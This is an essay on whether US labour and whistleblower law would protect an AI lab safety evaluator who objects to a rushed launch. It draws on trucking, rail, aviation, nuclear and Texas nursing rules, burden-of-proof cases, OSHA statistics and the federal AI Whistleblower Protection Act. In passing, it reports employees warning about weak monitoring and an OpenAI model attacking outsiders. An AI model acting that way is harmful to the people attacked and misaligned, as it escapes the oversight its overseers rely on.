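James Hornbuckle drove long-haul routes for Yellow Freight from Charlotte, North Carolina. On 8 April 1991 he got up at 5 a.m. after ten hours' rest and waited for a job. Dispatchers kept telling him one was coming soon but did not call until about 2 p.m. His truck then needed a repair, so he did not leave for Jacksonville, Florida, until 5:30 p.m. Around half past midnight, after nineteen and a half hours awake, he noticed he was crossing the line, and other drivers told him he was weaving. He pulled over, slept for an hour and a half and arrived an hour later than the company expected.

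Yellow Freight wrote to him that he had "delayed freight and equipment" and threatened more serious discipline next time. He asked his manager to remove the letter from his file. The manager refused, and the next day sent two more letters and suspended him for three days, citing delays of 15 and 18 minutes on other trips.

An administrative law judge sided with the company, but the Secretary of Labor overruled him. In *Yellow Freight Systems v. Robert B. Reich* (1993), a federal appeals court upheld the Secretary's decision in an opinion by Judge Wilkinson. The company had to remove all three letters and pay Hornbuckle any wages he had lost. It had argued that he could have arranged more rest before the trip, and a dissenting judge accepted much of that argument. The majority answered that fatigue is not always predictable, and that a driver who expected a penalty for stopping might keep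 driving.

The award was only three days' wages, but the case shows that the law covers reprimands and short suspensions as well as dismissals. Others have been awarded more. FleetOwner's *Fleet ordered to pay $131,000 to driver terminated for refusing to violate* (2013) reported that OSHA ordered Brillo Motor Transportation to reinstate a driver it had dismissed for refusing to exceed the hours limit, and to pay him over $131,000. In 2015 Oak Harbor Freight Lines suspended a driver who felt too unwell to drive. Heavy Duty Trucking's *OSHA Fines Trucking Firm over Driver Suspension* (2015) put his compensation at $354 and the punitive damages at $20,000. OSHA found that the company's attendance policy encouraged people to drive while sick or exhausted. Companies can appeal against such orders, so the drivers did not necessarily receive these sums.

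The case against Asphalt Specialists is closer to a refusal to sign a document than a refusal to drive. A driver had complained about the hours and refused to sign an affidavit denying that the company made him work longer than the law allowed. After the company dismissed him, OSHA ordered it to take him back and pay $44,379 in back wages, $30,000 in compensatory damages and $200,000 in punitive damages, according to the US Department of Labor.

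### What the trucking rules leave out

A driver can refuse a particular trip, but she cannot use the statute to challenge a schedule that complies with the hours rules. A Walmart driver named Stauffer argued that the company's practice of waking drivers to move trailers was unsafe. The Board replied that he was asking for new regulations, which only the Department of Transportation could make. Another driver, Eash, presented scientific studies on broken and daytime sleep. He lost because he had testified that he needed six hours of sleep in 24, and the evidence showed that he had slept longer than that.

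Decisions in the US Department of Labor digest also depend on what the driver says at the time. A man who said "I'm sick. I'm going home" just after quarrelling with his supervisor was not protected, because he gave no safety reason. By contrast, the Board held that a driver named Melton could refuse to drive because he expected to become fatigued later in the trip. He had expected to leave at 6 a.m. and was still waiting after midday, with a nine-hour drive ahead.

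The Board has interpreted "refusing" more generously. Alphonse Maddin's trailer broke down in freezing weather, and a manager told him to stay with it. He unhooked the trailer and drove away in the cab. The Board treated this as a refusal to operate the truck as the manager had ordered, even though he drove it. A worker who does the job in a safer way than her manager ordered may therefore have the same protection as one who stops.

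A driver who makes a protected refusal can still lose his job because of the rest of his record. In the Administrative Review Board's *Clarence Scott v. Roadway Express, Inc* (1999), the company had broken the law by sending a driver warning letters for staying home sick. But he had received about 50 warning letters in five and a half years, and the Board accepted that Roadway would have dismissed him anyway.

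### Railway staff and airline pilots

American train crews may work for at most 12 consecutive hours and must then have at least 10 hours off. Under 49 USC 20109, a railway may not punish employees for recording their hours accurately, reporting a hazardous condition in good faith or refusing to break a federal safety rule. The protection for accurate records matters because managers could otherwise evade the limit by making staff record the wrong hours.

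The railway statute also covers refusing to approve something, which is what the evaluator does in act (d). An employee responsible for inspecting or repairing equipment, track or structures may refuse to authorise their use if she believes they are hazardous. The conditions are much the same as under OSHA's general rule on refusing dangerous work, including an imminent danger of death or serious injury, but the danger need not be to her. Unlike a track inspector who can point to a cracked rail, the evaluator may not know whether her model is dangerous.

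Under 14 CFR 117.5, an airline pilot must state before each flight that she is fit for duty. If she reports that she is too tired, the airline may not let her continue, so a manager who overrules her puts the airline in breach. The FAA tightened its fatigue rules after a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009 and killed 50 people, and the new rules took effect in 2014. Investigators concluded that fatigue had probably impaired the pilots, but they could not determine how much it contributed to the crash.

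The rule does not apply to cargo-only flights unless the airline opts in, because the FAA judged that the cost would exceed the benefit. Section 117.5 also does not forbid retaliation, so a pilot whose airline punishes her for reporting fatigue has to rely on AIR21, her union contract or the airline's own policy. AIR21 does not mention refusals, so a pilot who refuses to fly should say explicitly that flying would break the fatigue rule.

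### Nuclear plant workers

Under 10 CFR 26.205, covered workers at a nuclear plant may work no more than 16 hours in any 24 hours, 26 hours in any 48 hours, and 72 hours in any seven days. They must normally have 10 hours off between shifts, and a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days. The plant must also either give them regular days off or keep their average week at or below 54 hours.

Managers can waive these limits, but not to save time. A senior shift manager must decide that the extra work is necessary to prevent or reduce a safety problem, or to keep the site secure. A supervisor must also assess the worker face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work starts, and find that she can do it safely. The one concession to schedules is that the plant may give staff fewer days off during the first 60 days of a shutdown for refuelling or repairs.

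Section 26.209 contains the right to stop. If someone working under a waiver declares that she is too tired to do the job safely, the plant must take her off it immediately, or find a replacement if she has to stay until one arrives. She must then have a break of at least 10 hours before returning to that work. For self-declarations more generally, section 26.211 bars the plant from concluding that a worker is fit merely because her hours were within the limits. This is more favorable to the worker than the trucking decisions, which require the driver to prove that she was impaired.

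The nuclear industry is the strictest of these, but its limits on working hours cover only reactor operators, security officers and some maintenance, chemistry, radiation-protection and fire staff. They leave out most engineers who do analysis at a desk, whose work is most like an AI evaluator's. George Galatis, the engineer who exposed the early refuelling at Millstone, would probably not have been covered.

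Applied to her five fourteen-hour days, the limits give different answers:

| Worker | Main limits | Would her schedule be legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 11 hours' driving within 14 hours; 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8 if the company operates daily | Yes, at a company that operates daily, if she drives for no more than 11 hours a day |
| Train crew | 12 hours on duty | No |
| Passenger airline pilot, crew of two | 9 to 14 hours on duty, depending on start time and number of flights; 60 hours in 7 days | No |
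| Nuclear plant operator | 16 hours in 24; 26 in 48; 72 in 7 days | No, because two such days make 28 hours |

### Nurses in Texas

A nurse who walks off an understaffed ward may leave her patients with nobody. If she stays and something goes wrong, the state nursing board may discipline her for accepting an unsafe assignment. Texas deals with this through a procedure called safe harbor, which protects her while she keeps working:

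1. A nurse believes in good faith that an assignment would violate her duty to a patient, for example because she has too many patients. She tells her supervisor that she is invoking safe harbor, either before she starts or when the assignment changes during her shift.
2. She fills in a short form giving the date, time and place, who made the assignment and why she objects. If her patients cannot wait, she can object aloud and the supervisor writes it down.
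3. She may then carry out the assignment.
4. Before leaving work, she submits a fuller account.
5. A peer review committee, made up mostly of nurses, decides within 14 days whether the assignment violated her duty. Nobody with authority over her employment may sit on it.
6. The head of nursing reviews the finding and tells her the result within 48 hours. The head may reject the finding only if she believes in good faith that the committee got it wrong.

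The hospital may not punish the nurse for requesting safe harbor, and the nursing board may not discipline her for carrying out the assignment while the review is pending. Safe harbor doesn't protect her from a patient's lawsuit. It also doesn't add a nurse to the ward that night, but it creates a record of who made the decision and what that person knew.

A procedure like this one would have let Catherine Coward, the Georgia nurse who lost her claim over understaffing, file her objection at the start of a shift without having to find a law against understaffing.

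Texas protects outright refusal separately. A hospital may not punish a nurse for refusing an act that would violate the state's nursing rules or give grounds for reporting her to the board, as long as she gives that reason when she refuses.

The rules on overtime are simpler. The American Nurses Association counts 18 states that restrict mandatory overtime for nurses, including Texas, New York and California. A Texas hospital nurse may refuse to stay beyond her scheduled hours without showing that she is tired or that anyone is in danger. The exceptions include disasters, unforeseen emergencies and procedures already under way. The Texas ban does not cap the length of a shift, so a hospital could still schedule a fourteen-hour shift in advance. The ban mainly stops managers from extending a shift at short notice, which is roughly what the lab did to the evaluator.

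### Does fatigue cause mistakes?

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan et al., 2004) reports the best-known experiment, a randomised trial at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Interns (first-year doctors) worked either the traditional schedule, with frequent shifts of 24 hours or more, or a new one without them. A companion study found that the change cut their average working week from 85 hours to 65. Observers followed the interns around the clock, covering 634 admissions.

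On the traditional schedule, interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 100 on the new one. Serious diagnostic errors fell from 18.6 to 3.3. The observers knew which schedule each intern was on, but the doctors who classified the errors did not. The trial was too small to show whether fewer patients came to harm.

Two later trials did not find that shorter hours made patients safer. Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) compared standard limits on trainee surgeons' hours with looser ones at 117 American programmes. About 9% of patients in each group died or had serious complications. Landrigan and colleagues (2020) found more serious errors in six children's intensive care units when doctors did not work 24-hour shifts, 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79. But doctors on the shorter shifts were looking after 8.8 patients each instead of 6.7, and the difference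 in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for workload, which suggests that shorter hours do not help much if doctors have to fit the same work into them.

The evaluator's fourteen-hour days are much shorter than the interns' longest shifts. Rogers and colleagues (2004) studied shifts closer to fourteen hours, using diaries in which 393 hospital nurses recorded 5,317 shifts. The odds of an error were about three times higher on shifts of at least 12.5 hours. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because a bad day on the ward can cause both a long shift and mistakes.

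*Need for Sleep* (Fucci et al., 2018) compared 45 software students on the same programming task after some of them had stayed up all night. The sleepless group's code scored about 50% lower for quality. These students were novices, and the tired ones had not slept at all, so the result is weak evidence about an experienced evaluator who has slept for six hours.

Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) tested that milder kind of sleep loss in a laboratory by limiting healthy adults to eight, six or four hours in bed a night for two weeks. Those allowed six hours or less got steadily worse at tests of attention and memory, eventually performing as badly as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep. They barely noticed the decline. A right to stop is therefore not enough on its own, because a tired worker may not realise that she needs it, whereas a limit on hours applies even if she doesn't.

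No known published trial has measured errors by AI evaluators working different hours. The medical findings probably carry over in direction, since spotting a dangerous ability in a model's answers, like making a diagnosis, means judging from incomplete evidence. The size of the effect is unknown. An evaluator can rerun a test the next morning and ask a colleague to check it, which a doctor in an emergency often can't do, but a Friday launch leaves much less time for checking. Five long days might do little harm to an evaluator who sleeps well, and the experiments she has to drop may matter more than her mistakes in the ones she runs.

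### The evaluator's refusal under the trucking and nursing rules

Suppose the trucking rules applied to AI labs, with "signing off" in place of "driving". In act (d), the evaluator has tested for 70 hours in five days and refuses to sign off.

If she relied on the fatigue rule, she would have to prove that she was too tired to judge the results safely. Her hours would support her claim, but hours weren't enough for Eash, so she would also need a record of how little she had slept or what mistakes she had made. If she relied on a reasonable fear of serious injury, she would first have to ask the lab for the missing experiments and be refused. She would also need some sign that the model was dangerous, the same difficulty she faces under SB 53.

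The rule on schedules would suit her better. The plan called for 80 hours of testing and the lab gave her 70, just as a trucking company might allow seven hours for an eight-hour run. If the plan was right, she could not finish without skipping something. The lab would reply that the plan was only an estimate and that the work had gone faster than expected. A trucking company can't call a speed limit an estimate, because the government sets it.

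The trucking rules would also forbid her manager from threatening to keep her off all future launches unless she signed, even if he never carried out the threat. Under the Maddin decision, she could sign for the experiments she had finished and withhold approval of the rest, and her refusal would be protected if signing for everything would have broken a safety rule.

Under the Texas nursing procedure, an AI evaluator asked to approve a model before all the experiments were done would not have to refuse. Before signing, she would submit a written request stating who had asked for her approval, when, and which experiments were missing. She could then sign, and the lab could not punish her for the request. She would need to prove only that she had made it in good faith, not that the model was dangerous. If she still refused to sign, she would have to rely on the separate Texas rule on refusals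 and name the professional duty that signing would violate. Nurses have a licensing board that sets such duties, but AI evaluators do not.

Texas's safe harbor rule lets a nurse keep working while a committee reviews her objection, because her patients need care that night. The committee has 14 days, so a similar rule at an AI lab would protect a worker's job but wouldn't delay a model due out on Friday. Most model launches could be delayed for two weeks without harming anyone except the lab.

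## Can an employee prove retaliation, and how often do claims succeed?

Suppose the lab fires the evaluator 40 days after she objected to the Friday launch. It says it fired her for forwarding a test log to an outside evaluator without permission. She did forward it, but she believes the lab would have overlooked this if she had not objected to the deadline. Whether she wins depends largely on what each side has to prove, which varies among American statutes.

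### What must each side prove?

Section 11(c), the federal workplace-safety rule, would apply if she had complained that the hours were damaging her health. OSHA reads it as requiring "but for" causation, so she would have to show that she would probably still have her job if she had not complained. The complaint need not be the only cause.

The aviation statute AIR21 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act divide the burden of proof between employee and employer. The employee has to show only that her report was probably a contributing factor in her dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. California judges tell juries that "clear and convincing" means "highly probable".

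The two rules can produce opposite results on the same evidence. Suppose a jury accepts that her complaint played some part, and then considers how likely it is that the lab would have dismissed anyone who forwarded that log:

| Chance that the lab would have dismissed her anyway | "But for" rule | Contributing-factor rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | She wins | She wins |
| 60% | She loses | She wins |
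| 95% | She loses | She loses |

Clear and convincing evidence has no official percentage, but a 60% probability is plainly too low. The contributing-factor rule therefore helps employees most when the employer had both a legitimate reason and a retaliatory one.

### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray wrote research reports at UBS on commercial mortgage-backed securities, and SEC rules required him to certify that the reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew the reports. The supervisor told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him, despite having recently given him a strong review. UBS dismissed Murray. A jury found for him under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent.

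The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in 2024. According to the syllabus in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC, 601 U.S. ___ (2024)* (2024), an employee must prove that the report contributed to the decision, but not that the employer bore any ill will. The Court reasoned that the law already protects innocent employers, because they can defend themselves by showing that they would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who made no report.

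Under this rule, it would be enough for the evaluator to show that her manager decided people who object to launches are bad for the schedule, even if he was not angry with her. In a concurring opinion quoted by Ogletree Deakins, Justice Alito added that the protected conduct must still have been "a reason for the adverse decision".

Murray, who had sued in 2014, still lost his award in February 2025, when the appeals court set aside the $903,300 verdict and $1.77 million for legal bills, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The appeals court held that the whistleblowing must actually have helped cause the dismissal. On 24 November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*.

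In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), Murray said that eight other appeals courts use the wider definition, so an employee's chances may depend on where she sues. He also argued that the stricter definition prevents employees from relying on close timing and the employer's knowledge, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). That seems overstated, because although the ruling changed what jurors must find, they can presumably still infer it from the same evidence. But a defence lawyer in New York, where the stricter definition applies, can now argue more forcefully that suspicious timing is not enough.

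### California's rules

Section 1102.6 of the California Labor Code also has two steps. The employee must first show that retaliation was a contributing factor in the employer's action. The employer then has to show, to the same "clear and convincing" standard, that lawful reasons unconnected with the report would have led it to do the same thing anyway, as Justice Kruger explained in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022). SB 53 puts the same burden on a lab when a covered employee sues over a report of catastrophic danger.

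Before *Lawson*, some courts applied an older test from discrimination law, under which the employer only has to offer evidence of a lawful reason and the employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext. Wallen Lawson, a manager at the paint maker PPG, had reported his supervisor's scheme to "mis-tint" unpopular colours so that the company would not have to buy them back. PPG dismissed him, citing poor performance. A federal court rejected his claim because he could not prove pretext, according to Proskauer's *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc., 12 Cal. 5th 703 (2022)* (2022). The appeals court thought the outcome depended on which test applied, so it asked California's Supreme Court, which chose the test in section 1102.6.

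After *Lawson*, an employee can win even if the employer's stated reason is true, as long as her report contributed to the employer's decision and the employer fails to prove that its stated reason would have been enough on its own. This standard helps the evaluator, who did forward the log.

She can also use a presumption that California's SB 497 created in 2024. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected act, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts it. The lab dismissed her on day 40, so the presumption applies and makes the first step of her case easy. But it may not help her much, because a jury might well infer a link from such a short gap without it, and the lab can still use its defence.

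The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers reports of lawbreaking under section 1102.5. Section 98.6 does not mention SB 53's separate protection for reports of catastrophic danger, so the evaluator has another reason to rely on her complaint about the safety framework. A manager who knows the rule could also avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91 to retaliate.

### The forwarded log

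In a California court, the evaluator's case would go through three steps:

1. She proves that she made a protected report. Telling her manager that the lab was dropping experiments promised in its safety framework, act (b), should qualify.
2. She proves that the report contributed to her dismissal. She has the presumption, and can add anything hostile that managers said or wrote during the 40 days.
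3. The lab proves it highly probable that it would have dismissed her for forwarding the log even if she had never objected.

Most of the argument would be about the lab's defence. The lab would probably lose if two colleagues had sent similar logs to the same evaluator and received only a warning. It would also struggle if it had searched her email only after she objected, or if staff often shared logs and nobody enforced the rule. But it would probably win, even if her manager was pleased to see her go, if an automatic alert had flagged the message, a security officer who knew nothing of her objection had investigated it, and the lab had already dismissed two other people for the same thing.

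An invented reason is much easier to attack. The Californian company Bio-Rad fired its top lawyer, Sanford Wadler, in 2013 after he reported suspected bribery in China. The company produced a critical performance review dated two months before the dismissal, but data in the file showed that someone had created it a month after the dismissal. A jury awarded Wadler nearly $11 million in 2017, which an appeals court reduced to about $8 million.

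The evaluator has no forged document to expose, so she has to argue about what the lab would have done to another employee who leaked. The evidence for that is mostly in the lab's personnel files. She could demand those files in a lawsuit, but a young company may have few comparable cases and can say that the earlier leaks were less serious. Her timing evidence is also weaker, because the leak was closer to her dismissal than her objection was. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 would be in a somewhat better position if they sued, because they deny leaking anything confidential.

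She may have lost the case because she sent the log to a private evaluator, which is not on SB 53's list of recipients. If she had sent it to California's Attorney General to report a breach of SB 53, sending it would have been part of the protected report, and the lab would have had difficulty calling it an independent reason for dismissing her.

### Documents, time limits and arbitration

Employees who expect a dispute often copy documents as evidence, but doing so can damage their case. Christine McKennon, a secretary at a Nashville newspaper, copied confidential financial papers because she feared for her job. Her employer found out only after it had dismissed her. In 1995 the Supreme Court let her age-discrimination claim continue. But it ruled that if an employer proves it would have dismissed an employee for the copying alone, the employer generally does not have to reinstate her or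 pay wages for the period after it found out.

A company may also sue over copied files. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a breach-of-contract claim against Mary Cafasso, who had copied almost 11 gigabytes of files from a defence contractor while preparing a fraud case. The judges accepted that whistleblowers may sometimes need documents but found that she had taken far too many. The evaluator would be safer relying on a dated email stating her objection than on a private copy of the log.

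Time limits cause fewer problems in California than under federal law. An employee has one year to complain to the Labor Commissioner and generally three years to sue under section 1102.5. The federal limits for a complaint to OSHA range from 30 days under section 11(c) to 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley. These periods normally start when the employer tells the employee she is dismissed, so if she spends a month negotiating severance, she could lose her section 11(c) claim.

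Her contract may also keep her out of court. Many American employers require staff to take disputes to private arbitration. California passed a law to stop employers from making this a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court blocked it in 2023. Sarbanes-Oxley makes arbitration clauses unenforceable for claims under that act, but SB 53 has no such provision. An arbitrator would apply the same burdens of proof, but the hearing would be private and the evaluator would have little chance of overturning a bad decision on appeal. An arbitration clause would not normally prevent the Labor Commissioner from suing the lab.

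### Lost pay and unvested equity

Lab staff often receive much of their pay as equity that vests over several years, and someone who is dismissed usually loses whatever has not vested. Suppose the evaluator earns $300,000 a year and has a grant of $1.2 million that vests evenly over four years. The lab dismisses her after one year, and six months later she finds a job at the same salary but without equity. She has lost $150,000 in salary and $900,000 in unvested equity, so an award that covered only her salary would replace about a seventh of her loss.

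A court can include unvested equity in a fired employee's damages, but she would have to show she would probably have stayed until it vested. The lab could reply that her job was at-will and might have ended lawfully a month later. Shares in a private company are also hard to value because they have no public market price. If her new employer gives her equity, the court will probably deduct its value from her award. Reinstatement would avoid most of these problems by letting the original grant continue to vest, though few people want to return to a manager they have just sued.

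Punitive damages could add much more. They made up $5 million of Wadler's award, which came partly from a claim under California's public-policy exception. But a jury can award them only for malicious, oppressive or fraudulent conduct, and a lab that had dismissed someone for a real leak would have a good defense against that accusation.

### How often do OSHA complaints succeed?

The most detailed public figures on outcomes come from OSHA. In May 2026 OSHA's statistics page still gave fiscal year 2023 as its latest. That year OSHA recorded these results:

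| Statute | Cases opened | Cases decided | Found to have merit | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn or moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety, section 11(c) | 2,309 | 2,688 | 12 | 675 | 1,550 | 451 |
| Trucking | 361 | 333 | 0 | 83 | 212 | 38 |
| Railways | 134 | 177 | 1 | 31 | 110 | 35 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 106 | 114 | 2 | 17 | 73 | 22 |
| Aviation, AIR21 | 64 | 66 | 2 | 9 | 43 | 12 |
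| Nuclear power | 13 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| All statutes | 3,243 | 3,649 | 23 | 868 | 2,154 | 604 |

OSHA found merit in only 0.6% of the cases it decided, down from 2% in fiscal year 2014, according to National Law Review. It dismissed 59%, but 24% ended in a settlement, which OSHA counts as a positive outcome for the employee. A merit finding usually means that OSHA sided with the employee and the employer still would not settle, so the 0.6% greatly understates how many employees got something. The figures do not show how much they got.

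Single-year numbers for nuclear and aviation cases are too small to interpret. From 2018 to 2023, OSHA found merit in 2 of 159 nuclear cases and 13 of 484 aviation cases. The NRC investigates retaliation separately and can reach a different conclusion from OSHA.

Employees do not clearly fare better under laws with an easier burden of proof. Section 11(c) has the stricter "but for" rule, yet 27% of its cases over the same six years ended in a settlement or a merit finding, compared with 28% of nuclear cases, 21% of Sarbanes-Oxley cases and 19% of aviation cases. The comparison is rough because the complaints differ, and some Sarbanes-Oxley cases move to federal court, where OSHA no longer counts the result.

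Many claims also fail before anyone considers the employer's motive. Law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and found that employees won only 3.6% of the cases OSHA decided. He attributed this partly to officials interpreting the law's coverage narrowly. An AI evaluator's claim could fail in the same way if a court decides she is not a covered employee or that her complaint about a deadline was not a protected report.

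OSHA also turns away most complaints before opening a case. In fiscal year 2025 it received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases, according to its 2027 budget request. If those cases turned out as cases did in 2023, about 6% of complaints would end in a settlement or a merit finding. That figure makes the system look worse than it is, because many of the complaints belonged with another agency.

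Employees also face a long wait, with pending cases averaging 151 days old in 2025, down from 187 the year before. OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The agency has proposed keeping enforcement of only section 11(c) and moving the other 24 statutes, including those on aviation and nuclear power, to a new Office of Civil Rights, along with 38 of the staff.

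None of these figures covers claims under California law, which most lab staff would bring. SB 53 is too new to have a success rate. Devin Kim's suit against xAI will not directly test SB 53's retaliation rules, because xAI dismissed him before the act took effect. The Attorney General's annual summaries will cover what employees reported, but not necessarily what happened to them afterwards.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

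OSHA's figures leave out anyone who suffered retaliation but never filed a complaint. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) instead examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. One in five concerned safety violations. For each case, the researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

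Of the 30 whistleblowers studied, 57–67% faced retaliation. The lower figure assumes that no retaliation occurred where the sources were unclear, and the higher figure assumes that it did. Harassment was the most common form, at 27–37%, followed by unjust dismissal at 20–30%. Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

These percentages do not give the evaluator's odds. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, favours famous cases and contains only people whose reports succeeded. Retaliation can make a case famous, which would push the figure up, but the lists would miss anyone whose employer silenced them early. Even if the lists were representative, 17 cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

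The rate was even higher in an older study of large American corporate frauds (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010). In 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person claimed to have been dismissed, forced out or given significantly different duties. That sample also consists of people who exposed a major scandal. An evaluator who asks her manager for two more days is doing something much more ordinary, and in most offices she would not face retaliation for it.

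Beri and Baker also did not measure how often legal claims succeed. They identify only one person in the sample, former Boeing quality manager John Barnett, as having filed a retaliation claim. He filed it under AIR21 in 2017. OSHA dismissed it, and he appealed. He was still giving evidence when he died in March 2024.

### Do these laws prevent retaliation or only pay for it?

The pessimistic view is that whistleblower laws mainly compensate a few people, years later. Murray's case supports this, as does a simple calculation. Suppose one in three victims of retaliation complains, a quarter of complaints lead to a payment, and the average payment is $400,000. Each act of retaliation then costs the employer about $33,000 on average, or roughly six weeks of the evaluator's salary. That will not deter a company that expects to make millions from launching on time. Sayidali and colleagues add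 that remaining staff draw a lesson from cases that are almost impossible to prove, such as that of the OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode".

The optimistic view is that the laws protect staff mainly by deterring retaliation before anyone files a retaliation complaint. A manager who wants to dismiss an objector has to ask the company's lawyers, who may tell him to wait or to leave her alone. Nobody counts the dismissals this prevents, so a low success rate for claims is no evidence against deterrence. LawAI expects lawsuits to deter labs more than California's small fine does. A lawsuit can also force a lab to hand over its internal messages about a launch, which might worry executives more than the damages.

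The advice employers receive fits both views. Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that represents employers, tells companies to train managers about retaliation, document their decisions carefully and consult lawyers early. This probably prevents some impulsive dismissals. It also helps a company determined to remove someone build a file that will stand up in court.

The law is probably best at deterring the most obvious retaliation, such as firing someone for no other reason the week after she objects. It is a weaker deterrent once she has made a real mistake that the lab can cite, and weaker still against a dull assignment or a smaller bonus, which may not be worth suing over. Deterrence also depends on employees believing that the law will help them in time. OSHA warns that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards at all.

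## What would a law for AI lab staff have to say about deadlines?

An easier burden of proof does not help an employee if no statute protects what she did. The most detailed proposal in Congress for AI staff, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), would protect the evaluator if she told her manager about a specific danger. It contains nothing on refusing to sign off, working hours or how long a safety test should take.

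### What S. 1792 would protect

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, and the person reporting does not have to work on safety. A contractor hired for red-teaming would have the same rights as the evaluator. She could report either of two things that she reasonably believes to exist:

- an "AI violation", which means a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
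- an "AI security vulnerability", which means a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system.

The words about danger matter most, because they would protect employees who can't name a law that was broken or predict more than 50 casualties. Federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. This standard would probably have protected the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring. Their warning may not have counted as one about a "security vulnerability", since that definition concerns outsiders getting hold of a model, not a model attacking outsiders as OpenAI's did.

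Under the bill, an employee could report to her manager, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulator or law enforcement agency, or any member of Congress. The bill does not list journalists or private evaluators such as METR, so it would not have covered the three dismissed researchers' conversations with outside experts.

The bill also protects only "lawful" acts. A lab could argue that an employee acted unlawfully by disclosing a trade secret or breaking her confidentiality agreement. She could reply that the bill bars any contract from waiving or altering her rights. That argument is good if she only described a missing test to a regulator, but much weaker if she also downloaded the model's design.

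### How an employee would enforce it

S. 1792 borrows its procedure from AIR21, the aviation statute:

1. The employee complains to the Labor Department.
2. The department applies AIR21's burdens of proof, under which her report need only have been a contributing factor.
3. If the department has made no final decision after 180 days, she can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury.

The aviation procedure also lets the department order reinstatement that takes effect while the employer contests it.

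Legal 500 highlights the bill's six-year period for bringing a claim, but that period applies to the lawsuit, and an employee must complain to the department before she can sue. The bill sets no separate limit for that complaint, so AIR21's 90 days presumably apply, and an employee who relied on the six years could lose her claim by missing that earlier deadline.

If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, double her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including her legal costs. The evaluator who lost $150,000 in salary would receive $300,000 for it. Her $900,000 of unvested equity would be harder to recover. Unlike SB 53, the law would stop the lab from using an arbitration clause to keep her from going to the department or the court.

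### Where the federal bills stand in December 2026

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November, so the attempt evidently failed.

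A single opponent can block this route. On 16 September Senator Rand Paul stopped a bill that would have required a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. That objection would be weaker against S. 1792, which imposes no technical requirements.

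In June Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had filed nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment added contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists dozens of amendments to the defence bill as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators had filed them but the Senate had not taken them up. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only a committee. Amendment 6115 had therefore probably not had a vote.

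Negotiators can still add measures to the final text. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and that the final package could appear within days. She did not report any deal on whistleblowers. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but disputes over spending and Iran made its passage unusually uncertain this time, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

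If the final package leaves the protections out, S. 1792 will almost certainly expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They may find more support in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal protection for AI whistleblowers. A new bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

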